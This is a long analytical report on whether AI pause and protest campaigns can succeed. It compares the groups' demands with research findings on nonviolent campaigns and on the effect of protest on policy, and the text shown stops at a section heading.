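# What campaign outcome data say about the effectiveness of AI pause and protest movements

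## What do AI pause groups want, and what would count as success?

AI pause and protest movements are groups of citizens who campaign to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence, slow it, or bring it under public control. PauseAI began in 2023, and other groups have followed, mostly in the United States and Britain. Members of these groups have marched, petitioned, lobbied legislators, gone on hunger strike outside company offices and blocked the entrances. An AI pause is a halt, by law, treaty or agreement, to the development of AI systems more capable than today's. Campaigners also call it a "freeze" or "moratorium".

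Whether these efforts work is a separate question from whether a pause would be wise. It is more about campaigns than any one march, where a campaign is a sustained series of collective actions towards a stated goal. To answer it, we need a definition of success, and the groups do not share one.

### The groups, their demands and their rules

PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems, until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. Its proposal to governments (PauseAI, 2024) would stop the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Training is the computing-intensive stage in which a model learns from data. The limit would apply to any system that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations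 (basic steps of computer arithmetic) to train, or is likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. Every UN member state would sign a treaty creating an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would license large training runs and the release of new models. Companies passed the GPT-4 threshold long ago, so the proposal would now require them to stop an established practice.

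PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but does not expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals continue. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* gives this race, between companies and between states, as a reason why no pause exists yet. The group's code of conduct requires protesters to pledge to avoid physical and verbal violence and to obey local, regional and national law, which rules out illegal sit-ins and blockades. PauseAI otherwise accepts almost anyone who wants a pause and keeps party politics out of it, whether they worry about extinction, cyberattacks or the health of democracy.

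Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI smarter than humans. In its written proposal, Stop AI asks governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model that matches or exceeds GPT-4, to disband companies that only build such models, and to track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons. It also wants to phase out neural networks whose training took more than 10¹² operations, a ceiling ten trillion times lower than PauseAI's.

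The group breaks the law on purpose. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) likened its civil disobedience to that of the British climate groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, and its members use roadblocks and barricade company entrances. This is disruptive protest: nonviolent action that imposes costs or breaks rules. Stop AI draws its own line at violence. Announcing a sit-in at OpenAI's gate in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser wrote that the group refuses to work with any activist who has other than peaceful plans. In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made. Both Stop AI and PauseAI then condemned violence in any form, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

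Stop AI plans to win by drawing 3.5% of the US population into peaceful protest. It takes this threshold from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's research on campaigns that tried to overthrow governments, though it concedes that the figure is "only meant to show the power of peaceful protest". Campaigns to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede are called maximalist. A campaign to ban AGI is a reform campaign, which seeks to change a law, a policy or a company's conduct and leaves the government in place.

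Stop the AI Race asks for much less, and asks it of companies. Before a march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) called on Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to commit publicly to halting work on frontier models if all rival labs worldwide credibly did the same, with independent auditors to verify it. The novelist Robin Sloan, who joined another of the group's marches that July, admired the demand because the companies could conceivably meet it. Success is also easy to measure, since each chief executive has either made the commitment or not. But all three could make it without stopping any training runs, because the commitment would not bind them while any rival lab carried on. The group's organiser, Michael Trazzi, has on occasion asked for more. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, he called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors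 to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause inside the city.

ControlAI tries to persuade legislators. Its *Campaign Statement* calls on the British government to regulate the most powerful AI systems by binding law, and more than 100 UK parliamentarians, including some from the devolved legislatures, have backed it. The group drafted a full bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. It also asks the public to contact their MPs. The statement warns against superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, but does not mention a pause. IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* counts ControlAI among the campaigns bringing online criticism of AI, much of it in viral videos, into politics.

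Pull the Plug is another of these groups, but it has a different demand. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Pull the Plug's *About Us* describes a nonviolent movement that is not against AI. It wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who hear from experts, and to carry out whatever they decide about AI. That demand could be met whether an assembly voted for or against a pause. Pull the Plug called a march through central London for 5 December 2026 to demand regulation and democratic oversight. It had already organised a march with PauseAI in February, as PauseAI (2026) recounted, so people at the same march could disagree about whether it had succeeded.

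Climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions launched Irreplaceable in the United States in August 2026, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The group wants the public to decide how and where companies use AI, an economy that does not work for AI executives alone, and a slowdown, defined as preventing the development of systems that pose existential risks. Its tactics are petitions, walkouts and electoral pressure. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations, among them National Nurses United and Stop the AI Race, for a day of action on 20 October. The slogan for the day is "Freeze AI Now", but the group's *Our Plan* aims for binding regulations to be law by 1 January 2030. The group plans to gather supporters in 2026, form a coalition in 2027, press candidates in the 2028 elections and push a new Congress to act in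 2029. A dated goal is rare in this field and makes the group easier to hold to account, although such regulations could pass without any freeze having taken place.

Besides these six, *March to Stop Superintelligence* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) calls for a march in Washington to demand a treaty banning superintelligence. Some people also act largely on their own. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic.

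### Seven outcomes a study could measure

| Outcome | What a researcher could measure | Who aims at it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | News stories, broadcast time, web searches | Stop AI, through blockades |
| Public opinion | Answers to the same poll question before and after | All of them, as a means |
| Recruits | Members, volunteers, donations | Irreplaceable, in its first year |
| A company's decision | A public commitment, a cancelled project | Stop the AI Race |
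| A law | Bills introduced, passed and enforced | ControlAI, Irreplaceable |
| A treaty | Signatures, ratifications, inspections | PauseAI |
| An actual slowdown | Computing used in the largest training runs, rate of improvement in new models | PauseAI, Stop AI, Irreplaceable |

Some of the groups' goals don't fit into a single row of the table. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* describes PauseAI's mission as creating a global constituency that can generate enough political will. Researchers can't measure political will directly and would have to infer it from polls, recruitment and votes.

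A campaign can succeed on one outcome in the table and fail on the next. Insulate Britain, a climate group, blocked major roads to demand that the government insulate homes. The public disliked the tactic. Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies social movements, still credits the protests with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, Transformer reported. Insulate Britain declared that its direct action had not achieved its goals, but more moderate groups then gained ground on the same issue and policy changed. The campaign succeeded if judged by the number of news stories, but failed if judged by polling about the protesters. Judging it by policy requires deciding how much credit the protests deserve for the later change.

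People who want a pause care most about an actual slowdown, which can happen for reasons other than protest. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said in July 2026 that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In the same month, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Neither reported cause was related to a protest. The export controls interrupted the use of finished models but not the development of new ones, which is a reason to define a slowdown before counting any.

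### Why success is hard to measure

Suppose that a pause bill passes after a year of marches. The marches deserve credit only if the bill would have been less likely to pass without them. Their counterfactual influence is a difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(outcome with the protests) − P(outcome without the protests)

If a bill had a 30% chance of passing without the marches and a 35% chance with them, the marches' influence is 5 percentage points. Assuming that marches never sink a bill that would otherwise have passed, 30 of every 35 such bills that pass with marches would have passed anyway. Influence can also be negative, when protesters alienate legislators who were leaning their way. It is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without the marches.

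A claim by Stop the AI Race lacks this counterfactual. In September 2025 its activists asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to commit to stopping if every other lab stopped. Some months later he said that he would be open to it, but that international coordination was a bottleneck. "Public pressure works," the group concluded. The same announcement quotes Amodei, who had told an audience at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible. The group was only then bringing its request to Amodei. If he moved as far without the request as Hassabis did with it, the request may have changed little. Testing the claim requires this kind of comparison, though this one is not clean, because hunger strikers had been targeting AI labs in the San Francisco area as well as in London.

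Campaigners have good reason to remember victories, so the cases they cite may not be typical, a problem known as selection bias. Stop AI cites Just Stop Oil, which it credits with ending new oil and gas licences in Britain. Irreplaceable cites the million people who filled Central Park in June 1982 to demand a nuclear freeze. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, written by a member of Social Change Lab for Waging Nonviolence, credits staff walkouts with Google's exit from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for using AI in warfare, and activists with San Francisco's ban on facial recognition. Each of these claims may be right, but nobody can work out how often campaigns win from a list of wins. If 10 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and historians wrote up all 10 victories but only 10 of the 90 defeats, their readers would put the success rate at 50% instead of 10%. The same bias distorts judgements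 about tactics, because even if every famous victory involved a blockade, most of the forgotten defeats may have too.

Reverse causation is the mistake of taking an effect for a cause. Protest may make a demand popular, but a demand that is already becoming popular draws bigger crowds, and politicians may yield to it whether or not anyone marches. Irreplaceable's walkout came almost seven weeks after Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI, so it cannot have caused the bill. The bill may well have encouraged the walkout, and Irreplaceable used a quotation from Sanders to recruit for it.

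Sometimes protest and concession have a common cause. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could soon wipe out humanity. A PauseAI volunteer helped to organise an emergency protest in response, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Within a week of Coxon's warning, Amodei wrote in an essay that companies must improve their models more slowly. The resignation was a trigger event, a publicised event that suddenly draws attention to an issue, and it could have prompted both the protest and the essay without either affecting the other. Waging Nonviolence lists trigger events among five conditions for a movement to grow rapidly, along with shared grievances, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political openings. Most of these conditions could also lead to concessions without protest, so a fair test of protest has to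 compare cases where the conditions are similar.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have four main ways of working around these obstacles.

- Campaign datasets: researchers list many campaigns, record the size, tactics and result of each, and look for patterns. They can see which features accompany success across hundreds of cases, but the pattern alone does not establish that a feature caused the success, and it depends on which campaigns made the list.
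- Natural experiments: researchers look for an accident, such as rain on the day of a march, that made protests larger in some places than in others for reasons unrelated to politics. This is the nearest they come to measuring counterfactual influence on real votes or laws, though only for the protests that the accident happened to affect.
- Survey experiments: researchers assign people at random to read about, say, a legal march or a blockade, and then ask for their views. Random assignment removes reverse causation, so a difference in the answers is an effect of the text. Whether that effect lasts, or ever reaches a legislature, is beyond the method.
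- Case histories: historians follow one campaign through archives, minutes and interviews. They can trace how officials reached a decision and whether they had the protesters in mind, but they cannot derive a success rate from one case, and famous campaigns are likelier to find a historian.

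## Do nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones?

In the best-known campaign dataset, Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Stop AI takes its 3.5% threshold from the same line of research. The comparison is narrow because nearly all the campaigns were maximalist, meaning they sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede, and the violent ones were armed rebellions.

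### What the dataset counts

The first version of this comparison, Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), covered 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all but about ten of them maximalist. It left out major social and economic campaigns, including the US civil rights movement. It also left out spontaneous riots, because a campaign had to have recognisable leadership and a series of connected actions.

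Stephan and Chenoweth compiled their list of nonviolent campaigns from scholarship on civil resistance, checked it against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts which campaigns were missing. Most of the violent campaigns came from an update to Correlates of War, a database that includes a conflict within a state only if it caused at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as nonviolent if its members relied mainly on methods such as strikes, boycotts and protests, and as violent if they committed a significant amount of violence.

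Each campaign appears once, in its peak year, which is when the most people took part or, if nobody recorded numbers, when the campaign ended. A campaign succeeded if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. The second condition is about counterfactual influence, which the researchers had to judge case by case because they could not measure it. Lesser concessions, such as local autonomy for a movement that wanted independence, counted as limited success. Campaigns still under way in 2006 counted as failures.

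By these rules, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, later merged an updated NAVCO with a second list and extended the count to 2019. The merged list has 628 campaigns, 325 nonviolent and 303 violent. Success now meant winning within a year of the campaign's peak, but the gap in success rates hardly changed.

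| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded | Violent campaigns that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53% | 26% | Stephan and Chenoweth |
| 1900–2019 | 51% | 26% | Chenoweth |
| Since 2010 | under 34% | 8% | Chenoweth |

A single entry per campaign cannot show how the campaign developed, so other versions of NAVCO are more detailed. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) introduced NAVCO 2.1, which follows 389 maximalist campaigns year by year from 1945 to 2013 and records their size, the repression they met and the behaviour of the country's elites. *Days of Rage* (Chenoweth, Pinckney and Lewis) describes NAVCO 3.0, for which research assistants read news agency reports from 21 countries and coded more than 100,000 observations of separate events between 1991 and 2012.

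### Why would nonviolence work better?

The first step in Chenoweth and Stephan's explanation is that nonviolent campaigns are easier to join, so they attract more people, from more parts of society. Rebel leaders have to vet recruits and train them to fight. Joining a strike or a march takes less skill and commitment, is usually less dangerous, and does not require anyone to kill.

A large and varied movement can then reach the people whose cooperation keeps a government in power, and some of them stop cooperating. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came out against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. In Sudan in 2019, unions and professional associations withdrew their cooperation. Such people can change sides more easily when the movement does not threaten their lives. A government that shoots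 unarmed people may also lose supporters at home and abroad, an effect researchers call backfire.

Among campaigns that governments met with force, Stephan and Chenoweth found nonviolent ones more than six times as likely to succeed fully as violent ones. Mass defections by security forces more than quadrupled the chance of success. But Stephan and Chenoweth did not find that nonviolent campaigns produced significantly more of these defections, so the evidence for that link comes more from case histories than from statistics. They suggest that their measure missed civil servants and other civilians who changed sides, as happened in many of the 1989 revolutions in Europe. They had also expected repression to backfire and improve a nonviolent campaign's chances, but did not find that it did.

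The advantage also seems temporary. Williamson (2018), in *A long walk to freedom?*, analysed 250 campaigns between 1945 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones were more likely to succeed than violent ones only in their first several years. After that, participants gradually left and soldiers became less likely to defect. Armed groups won at a slow but fairly constant rate, since their strategy is to wear the government down.

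### Why has the success rate fallen?

Nonviolent maximalist campaigns succeeded most often in the 1990s, at a rate of 65%. By the 2010s that rate had roughly halved. The success rate of armed campaigns fell even more steeply, so the nonviolent lead grew from about two to one to about four to one. Activists who quote only this ratio leave out the decline in nonviolent success. Chenoweth and Shay date that decline from 2001. They also found that incidental violence by protesters had become more common in otherwise nonviolent campaigns.

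One explanation is that governments have become better at repression. In a 2017 article that Waging Nonviolence summarised, Chenoweth suggested that governments had learned to keep elites loyal, infiltrate and divide opposition movements, and strengthen their claim to legitimacy. Mass killings of nonviolent protesters had become rarer, but smaller-scale lethal force had become more common. Governments used it against 92% of nonviolent campaigns after 2007, compared with 80% between 1900 and 2006.

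By 2020 Chenoweth put more weight on changes in the campaigns themselves. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Organisers had come to rely on demonstrations, which they could call at short notice on social media, and neglected general strikes and other forms of noncooperation that put more pressure on a government. Over half of the nonviolent movements of the 2010s had a violent fringe, up from about a third in earlier decades. Chenoweth was less convinced that today's regimes are tougher, because observers tend to call a regime strong until it falls and weak afterwards.

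In a graduate student paper, *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, Holmberg (2023) tested some of this on NAVCO 2.1 by comparing 1945–1999 with 2000–2013. Campaigns in the later period mobilised fewer people and made less effective use of their opponents' dependence on the cooperation of others (leverage). Holmberg could not test the effect of social media or of over-reliance on demonstrations because data were lacking. The data stop in 2013, so they miss most of the 2010s.

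### Is "nonviolent" the right word?

A campaign can include riots and still count as nonviolent in NAVCO. Kadivar and Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, point out that Chenoweth and Stephan treated stone-throwing by Palestinian youths as violence in their case studies but counted only armed insurgency as violence in their statistics, so street fights and arson were classed as nonviolent. Benjamin Case makes the same criticism in *Street Rebellion*. A passage quoted in Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims* (2025) describes the real comparison as one between "armed struggle" and "civilian struggle".

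The objection to the label "nonviolent" is right. Chenoweth counts a violent flank in about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns, and Chenoweth and colleagues concede that datasets of whole campaigns may misclassify those that mixed their tactics. NAVCO can support the claim that mostly unarmed campaigns succeed more often than armed ones. That doesn't settle whether strictly peaceful campaigns do better than campaigns with some rioting, and critics disagree with Chenoweth on this question.

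In *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, Anisin (2020) sorted campaigns into four groups instead of two and added nineteenth-century cases and some that NAVCO had missed. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 61% for campaigns that used unarmed violence (such as rioting), 60% for those that used unarmed violence in reaction to state violence, and 30% for fully violent, armed campaigns.

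Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin (2021), in *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance*, doubt that the riots caused the extra success. Anisin never says how much violence moves a campaign out of the nonviolent group. Madagascar's 1991–1993 campaign was put in the unarmed violence group, although protesters threw rocks at only 2% of its 147 recorded events. Size could also explain the pattern, because big movements are more likely to win, to contain some rioters, and to have reporters present when someone throws a stone. Onken and colleagues also object to the nineteenth-century cases, because rebels could often match a government's weapons then but seldom can now.

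In an earlier study, Kadivar and Ketchley followed 103 countries that were not democracies, month by month from 1990 to 2004. They looked for liberalisation, defined as a rise of at least three points on a 21-point scale of democracy, and found that it tended to follow months with more riots. An increase of one standard deviation in riots, a measure of how much they usually vary, was associated with a rate of liberalisation about 8% higher. The figure was 13% for property damage and 15% for picketing, which is peaceful. When they put violent and nonviolent protest into the same model, the effect of violent protest was no longer statistically significant. They accept that something they did not measure may have caused both the riots and the reforms. Their results are stronger evidence that a democracy movement can succeed despite riots than that riots help it succeed.

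Onursal, Hobbs and Wells (2024) found in *Violence, what is it good for?* that, across 119 countries, governments made more concessions in years with more violent riots, and that the relationship depended on how democratic a country was. Their data are observational too, so widespread anger could have caused both the riots and the concessions. To study what rioting does for the rioters, Case interviewed activists for a 2021 article who had joined black bloc actions, in which militants mask themselves and move as a group. The interviews are relevant to why people keep turning out, but Case does not offer them as proof of cause and effect.

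### How many failures are missing?

The other main criticism is that the dataset misses some failed nonviolent campaigns. A peaceful movement that the police crush in its first month may leave almost no record, while an armed rebellion leaves bodies and news reports even when it loses. Stephan and Chenoweth named this as the major limitation of their study, and it would make nonviolence look more effective than it is. In a notice headed *NAVCO 2.0 Released*, the Josef Korbel School of International Studies described an early year-by-year version of the dataset as the full population of known cases, which excludes campaigns that went unrecorded.

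*Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) traced the sources of the original nonviolent cases. One main source was a study of transitions to democracy, which by its nature collects successes. Another was a bibliography that emphasized British examples and material in British libraries. The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq had earlier listed 13 South American campaigns that NAVCO had overlooked. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth acknowledged that the first version of NAVCO had missed some cases but replied that Lehoucq may have used different rules for including campaigns.

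Dworschak then reran the eight main statistical models from Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. These models compare campaigns while holding constant factors such as a country's population, its type of government and, in some versions, the number of participants. In three of the eight, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The book's table marks all three as significant because Chenoweth and Stephan tested nonviolence together with the number of participants, as a footnote explains. Dworschak also added invented but realistic failures to the fullest model that still showed an effect. Adding a single nonviolent failure was usually enough to make the effect no longer statistically significant.

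Missing failures affect the raw gap in success rates much less than they affect the claim that the gap remains after allowing for other differences between the campaigns. The model used the 134 campaigns with complete records, in which 29 of 50 nonviolent campaigns and 23 of 84 violent ones had succeeded. It would take about 56 missing nonviolent failures, more than the number of nonviolent campaigns in the sample, to make the two success rates equal. Chenoweth and Stephan made a similar check in their book and reached a similar conclusion.

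Campaign size is the difference that matters most, and it is hard to account for. If nonviolence wins by attracting crowds, comparing only campaigns of equal size hides that benefit. When Dworschak left size out, the effect of nonviolence grew and held up even with seven to 17 extra failures, depending on the model. But leaving size out introduces a different error, because a movement with wide popular support can stay peaceful, while a small, isolated one may see no option but violence. Popularity would then explain both the choice of tactics and the victory. Onken and colleagues, who are sympathetic to nonviolence, raise the same problem. Dworschak concludes that the book's statistics do not establish that either nonviolence or violence works better.

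Some of the decline in success rates since the 1990s could also come from better records, if researchers now count failed campaigns they would once have missed. Chenoweth notes that the internet has made it easier to learn of events that would once have gone unreported, and Dworschak thinks peaceful failures were the most likely to go unnoticed before social media.

### Does any of this apply to AI?

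NAVCO would class both PauseAI, which obeys the law, and Stop AI, which blocks gates, as nonviolent. The gap between the success rates of nonviolent campaigns (53%) and violent ones (26%) therefore doesn't show which group has the better approach. The gap is even less relevant to ControlAI, which lobbies lawmakers, because Stephan and Chenoweth's definition of nonviolent resistance excludes lobbying and legislating.

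The 53% figure also doesn't estimate a reform campaign's chances. Chenoweth points out that there have been thousands of campaigns since 1900 for labour rights, environmental justice, corporate accountability and policy change, but the success rates leave them out because data on them are harder to find. Reform campaigns might win more often than revolutions because they ask less of their opponents, or less often because a government that refuses them can usually stay in office. NAVCO 3.0 does record reformist goals, but only in 21 countries, which the researchers chose because they were of interest and drew disproportionately from the Middle East and Africa.

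Most of the governments these campaigns opposed were also far more repressive than those AI groups face. The evidence is mixed on whether that matters. In their 2008 article, Stephan and Chenoweth found that campaigns did better against more democratic governments, at least where the government responded with force. In the fuller models from their book, which Dworschak reproduced, the effect was close to zero.

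The mechanism is more likely to apply to AI campaigns than the success rates are. In an interview published by the Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that every opponent, including a corporation, relies on many people to maintain the status quo and becomes vulnerable when those people start to question their cooperation. At an AI company, researchers and engineers are the closest counterpart to soldiers. Employees can refuse a project, strike or resign, and those with rare skills are hard to replace. If the claim that staff walkouts pushed Google out of Project Maven is right, this mechanism has worked on a company. It would weaken if AI systems took over research that now needs willing employees.

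Investors could withhold money for new data centres, much as business owners in South Africa turned against a system they had profited from. Officials could refuse permits or press ministers from inside government to regulate. To use this route, an AI campaign would try to win over particular people a company depends on, rather than rely only on the size of its marches. Chenoweth's complaint about movements that rely too much on demonstrations applies to most AI groups. Irreplaceable's call for a walkout is closer to noncooperation, though it would have to attract people whose absence an AI company would notice.

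Other parts of the mechanism do not fit AI protests. A dictator may fall within days if soldiers stop obeying, but an AI company does not depend on soldiers. If the police declined to clear a blockade at OpenAI's gate, the company could still train models in data centres elsewhere. Backfire is also likely to be weaker, because it requires an act that the public sees as unjust, and people are less likely to see the lawful arrest of protesters blocking a road that way than shooting into a crowd. The low barrier to joining is also less of an advantage, because AI groups compete for public attention with other peaceful causes that are just as easy to join.

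Competition between AI companies is a further obstacle with no good parallel in NAVCO, where each campaign has a single main opponent. When engineers leave one AI company, a rival can hire them, and investors who sell one company's shares can buy another's. Even a campaign that stripped one company of its staff and money might only change which company leads, unless people withdrew their cooperation from the main competitors at about the same time or a government imposed the same limits on all of them.

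## Does protest change votes and laws in democracies?

Protest can change how people vote in democratic elections, and some evidence suggests it also changes how legislators vote. The evidence that it changes policy is weaker. In two well-known datasets that include reform campaigns, demands were at least partly met in between 40% and 50% of cases, but nobody knows how often they would have been met anyway. Researchers who have tried to isolate the effect of protest on policy have often found none, or found an effect only where politicians or the public already leaned toward the protesters' position.

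### How often do reform campaigns win?

In 1975 the sociologist William Gamson published *The Strategy of Social Protest*, an early systematic study of 53 American groups that challenged a government, employer or other authority between 1800 and 1945. The groups ranged from trade unions to a league of cyclists that wanted better roads. Gamson drew them at random from a much longer list compiled from historical works, so a defeated group was as likely to be selected as a victorious one, provided a historian had mentioned it.

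Gamson measured success in two ways. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. It won new advantages if those people got something the group had demanded. About half the groups won new advantages. Roughly two in five won both acceptance and new advantages, and a similar share won neither.

ControlAI would gain acceptance but no new advantages if ministers invited it to advise on a bill and then dropped the bill. The reverse would happen if Congress passed a pause but ignored everyone who had marched for one. Goldstone (2004) notes that Gamson counted a movement's entry into regular politics as a form of success even if it achieved none of its policy goals, a view that people who want a pause would presumably reject.

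Groups did better when they asked for less. Those that wanted to replace their opponents, rather than win something from them, almost always failed. Groups that split into factions also tended to lose. Gamson's most controversial finding was that "unruly" groups, those that used strikes or violence, succeeded more often than average, while those that suffered violence without fighting back did badly. He did not conclude that violence made groups succeed. Only a handful of his groups had used it, and he thought groups tended to fight when they were already strong.

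Other researchers later reanalysed the data, and the finding about goals held up best. Steedly and Foley (1979) found that success was most strongly associated with goals that left the opponent in place. Allies, unity, limited demands and a willingness to use sanctions such as strikes also helped. Frey, Dietz and Kalof (1992) again identified goals and unity as important.

Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis cast more doubt on the link between unruly tactics and success. He excluded the groups that wanted to displace their opponents and found that, among the rest, organisation and tactics made no difference to who won. He thought groups won when a national crisis, such as a war or a depression, gave them an opening. If he is right, the unruly groups may have won more often because they were active during such crises.

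Stop AI, which wants to disband some companies, most resembles the groups that nearly always failed. The other AI groups would leave the companies in business, though a long halt to frontier training would still threaten the companies' main work. The comparison is hard to take further because 53 groups is a small sample and the most recent date from 1945.

Ortiz, Burke and colleagues (2022), in *World Protests*, built a much larger and more recent database from news reports. It covers 906 protest episodes between 2006 and 2020, in 101 countries with 93% of the world's population. Each year in which an episode was active counts as a separate event, for a total of 2,809. An episode can be a campaign, a strike or a wave of riots, and many took place under autocratic governments, so only part of the database resembles AI activism.

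Ortiz and colleagues found that 42% of all the protests led to an "achievement", which they define broadly as any direct or indirect response, from the opponent or from society, that met the protesters' demands in some measure. For example, they count the global protests against genetically modified crops as a success because campaigners got what they wanted in Mexico, though not in other countries. By that rule, the worldwide campaign for an AI pause would count as a success if one country limited AI training.

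| Protests | Share with some achievement |
|---|---|
| **By demand** | |
| Political representation (democracy, corruption) | 42% |
| Economic justice (wages, austerity) | 42% |
| Civil rights | 42% |
| Global justice (climate, trade, international lenders) | 41% |
| **By place** | |
| North America | 46% |
| Europe and Central Asia | 39% |
| Global protests | 21% |
| **By opponent** | |
| Political parties and groups | 40% |
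| Financial sector | 25% |
| Group of 20 | 16% |

The type of demand makes almost no difference, but remote opponents are harder to influence. Ortiz and colleagues also think protesters are more likely to win concrete demands, such as a wage rise or the cancellation of a dam, than demands that would change who holds power. Stop the AI Race has a concrete demand, a public commitment from three chief executives. The treaty PauseAI wants is closer to the demands of global protests, which succeeded half as often as the average.

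The 42% figure probably overstates how effective protest is. The database includes only protests covered by at least one international or regional news outlet, so it misses small protests that failed without coverage. Ortiz and colleagues also don't estimate how many of the concessions would have happened without the protests, so 42% is an upper limit on how often protests that make the news cause a concession.

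### Does policy follow protest?

Gamson's critics disagreed about whether groups win through their own efforts or because circumstances favour them. *Useless Protest* (Giugni, 2007) tested this on the American environmental, antinuclear and peace movements between 1975 and 1995. Protest might change policy directly, it might first win over politicians or the public, who then change policy, or it might work only when politicians or the public are already supportive.

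Giugni counted demonstrations, blockades and other protests by the environmental, antinuclear and peace movements reported in the Sunday and Monday editions of the *New York Times*. He compared each year's total with the percentage change in policy the following year. He measured environmental policy by the Environmental Protection Agency's share of federal spending and by state environmental spending. He measured nuclear policy by nuclear power's share of electricity and the number of construction permits for new plants, and peace policy by defence's share of federal spending.

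On its own, protest had no measurable success. Giugni's coefficients show the strength of each relationship, from 0 (none) to 1 or −1 (perfect). The coefficient was 0.02 between environmental protests and the agency's budget, and −0.31 between antinuclear protests and nuclear output. The second was in the direction campaigners wanted but was not statistically significant. The only direct relationship that passed even a lenient test of significance was the opposite of what campaigners wanted, as defence spending grew faster after years with more peace protests (0.45).

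President Reagan's military build-up raised defence spending and also provoked peace marches, so a correlation between the two is not good evidence that the marches increased spending. A common cause like this can make protest look less effective than it is.

Protests did no better at changing policy indirectly. None of the three movements measurably shifted public opinion. Politicians made more statements in favour of peace after years with many peace protests, but defence spending did not fall after those statements.

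Giugni found some effects when protest and outside support coincided. He multiplied the number of environmental protests by the number of supportive statements from politicians, and the result predicted growth in the Environmental Protection Agency's budget (0.48). Adding public support for environmental spending to the product raised the figure to 0.66. Antinuclear protests combined with public opposition to new plants were associated with slower growth in nuclear output (−0.49). He found no such effect for any combination in the case of the peace movement. Lobbying seemed no more effective than protest, since the money that allied political action committees spent on elections had no significant effect on policy, alone or in combination.

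The evidence for these joint effects is thin. Giugni tested 25 combinations, and six were significant at the 10% level, including one in the wrong direction. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results, though this comparison is rough because the tests overlap. He also tested each combination without controlling for its separate components, as he acknowledges. Supportive statements from politicians had a coefficient of 0.37 with the agency's budget on their own and 0.48 when multiplied by protests, so the protests may have added little to what the politicians were already doing.

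The evidence that protest had no effect is also weak. Giugni had at most 20 yearly observations for each movement, too few to reliably detect a modest effect, and no coefficient smaller than 0.44 counted as significant. He argues that control variables, which he had too few years to include, would probably have weakened any effect he found. They often do, but the defence result is a counterexample, because controlling for Reagan's plans might have erased or reversed it. *Useless Protest* is good evidence against a large and regular effect of protest on budgets, but it can't rule out a small or occasional one.

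Giugni expected movements to struggle most when an issue touches a state's core interests and when foreign governments limit what the state can do. The peace movement faced both obstacles, which was his explanation for its failure. A campaign for a treaty to pause AI would face them too, because governments regard AI as a source of economic and military power and fear that rivals will continue. A domestic rule, such as a limit on children's use of chatbots, would be an easier target. Giugni's results support his point about foreign policy better than his point about core interests, since the antinuclear movement did about as well as the environmental movement.

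Reviews of the wider literature also report mixed results. In 2002, Burstein and Linton reviewed a decade of articles in major journals and found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy no more than about half the time. Giugni cites Burstein's argument that when a study finds a direct effect of protest, the effect shrinks or disappears once researchers account for public opinion. Protest could still affect policy indirectly if it helped shape that opinion.

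Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) point out that studies have looked almost exclusively at whether a law passed and neglected earlier steps, such as getting an issue onto Congress's agenda. By that standard, an AI campaign that led to years of hearings but no law would show no effect.

### What happened where it rained on the Tea Party?

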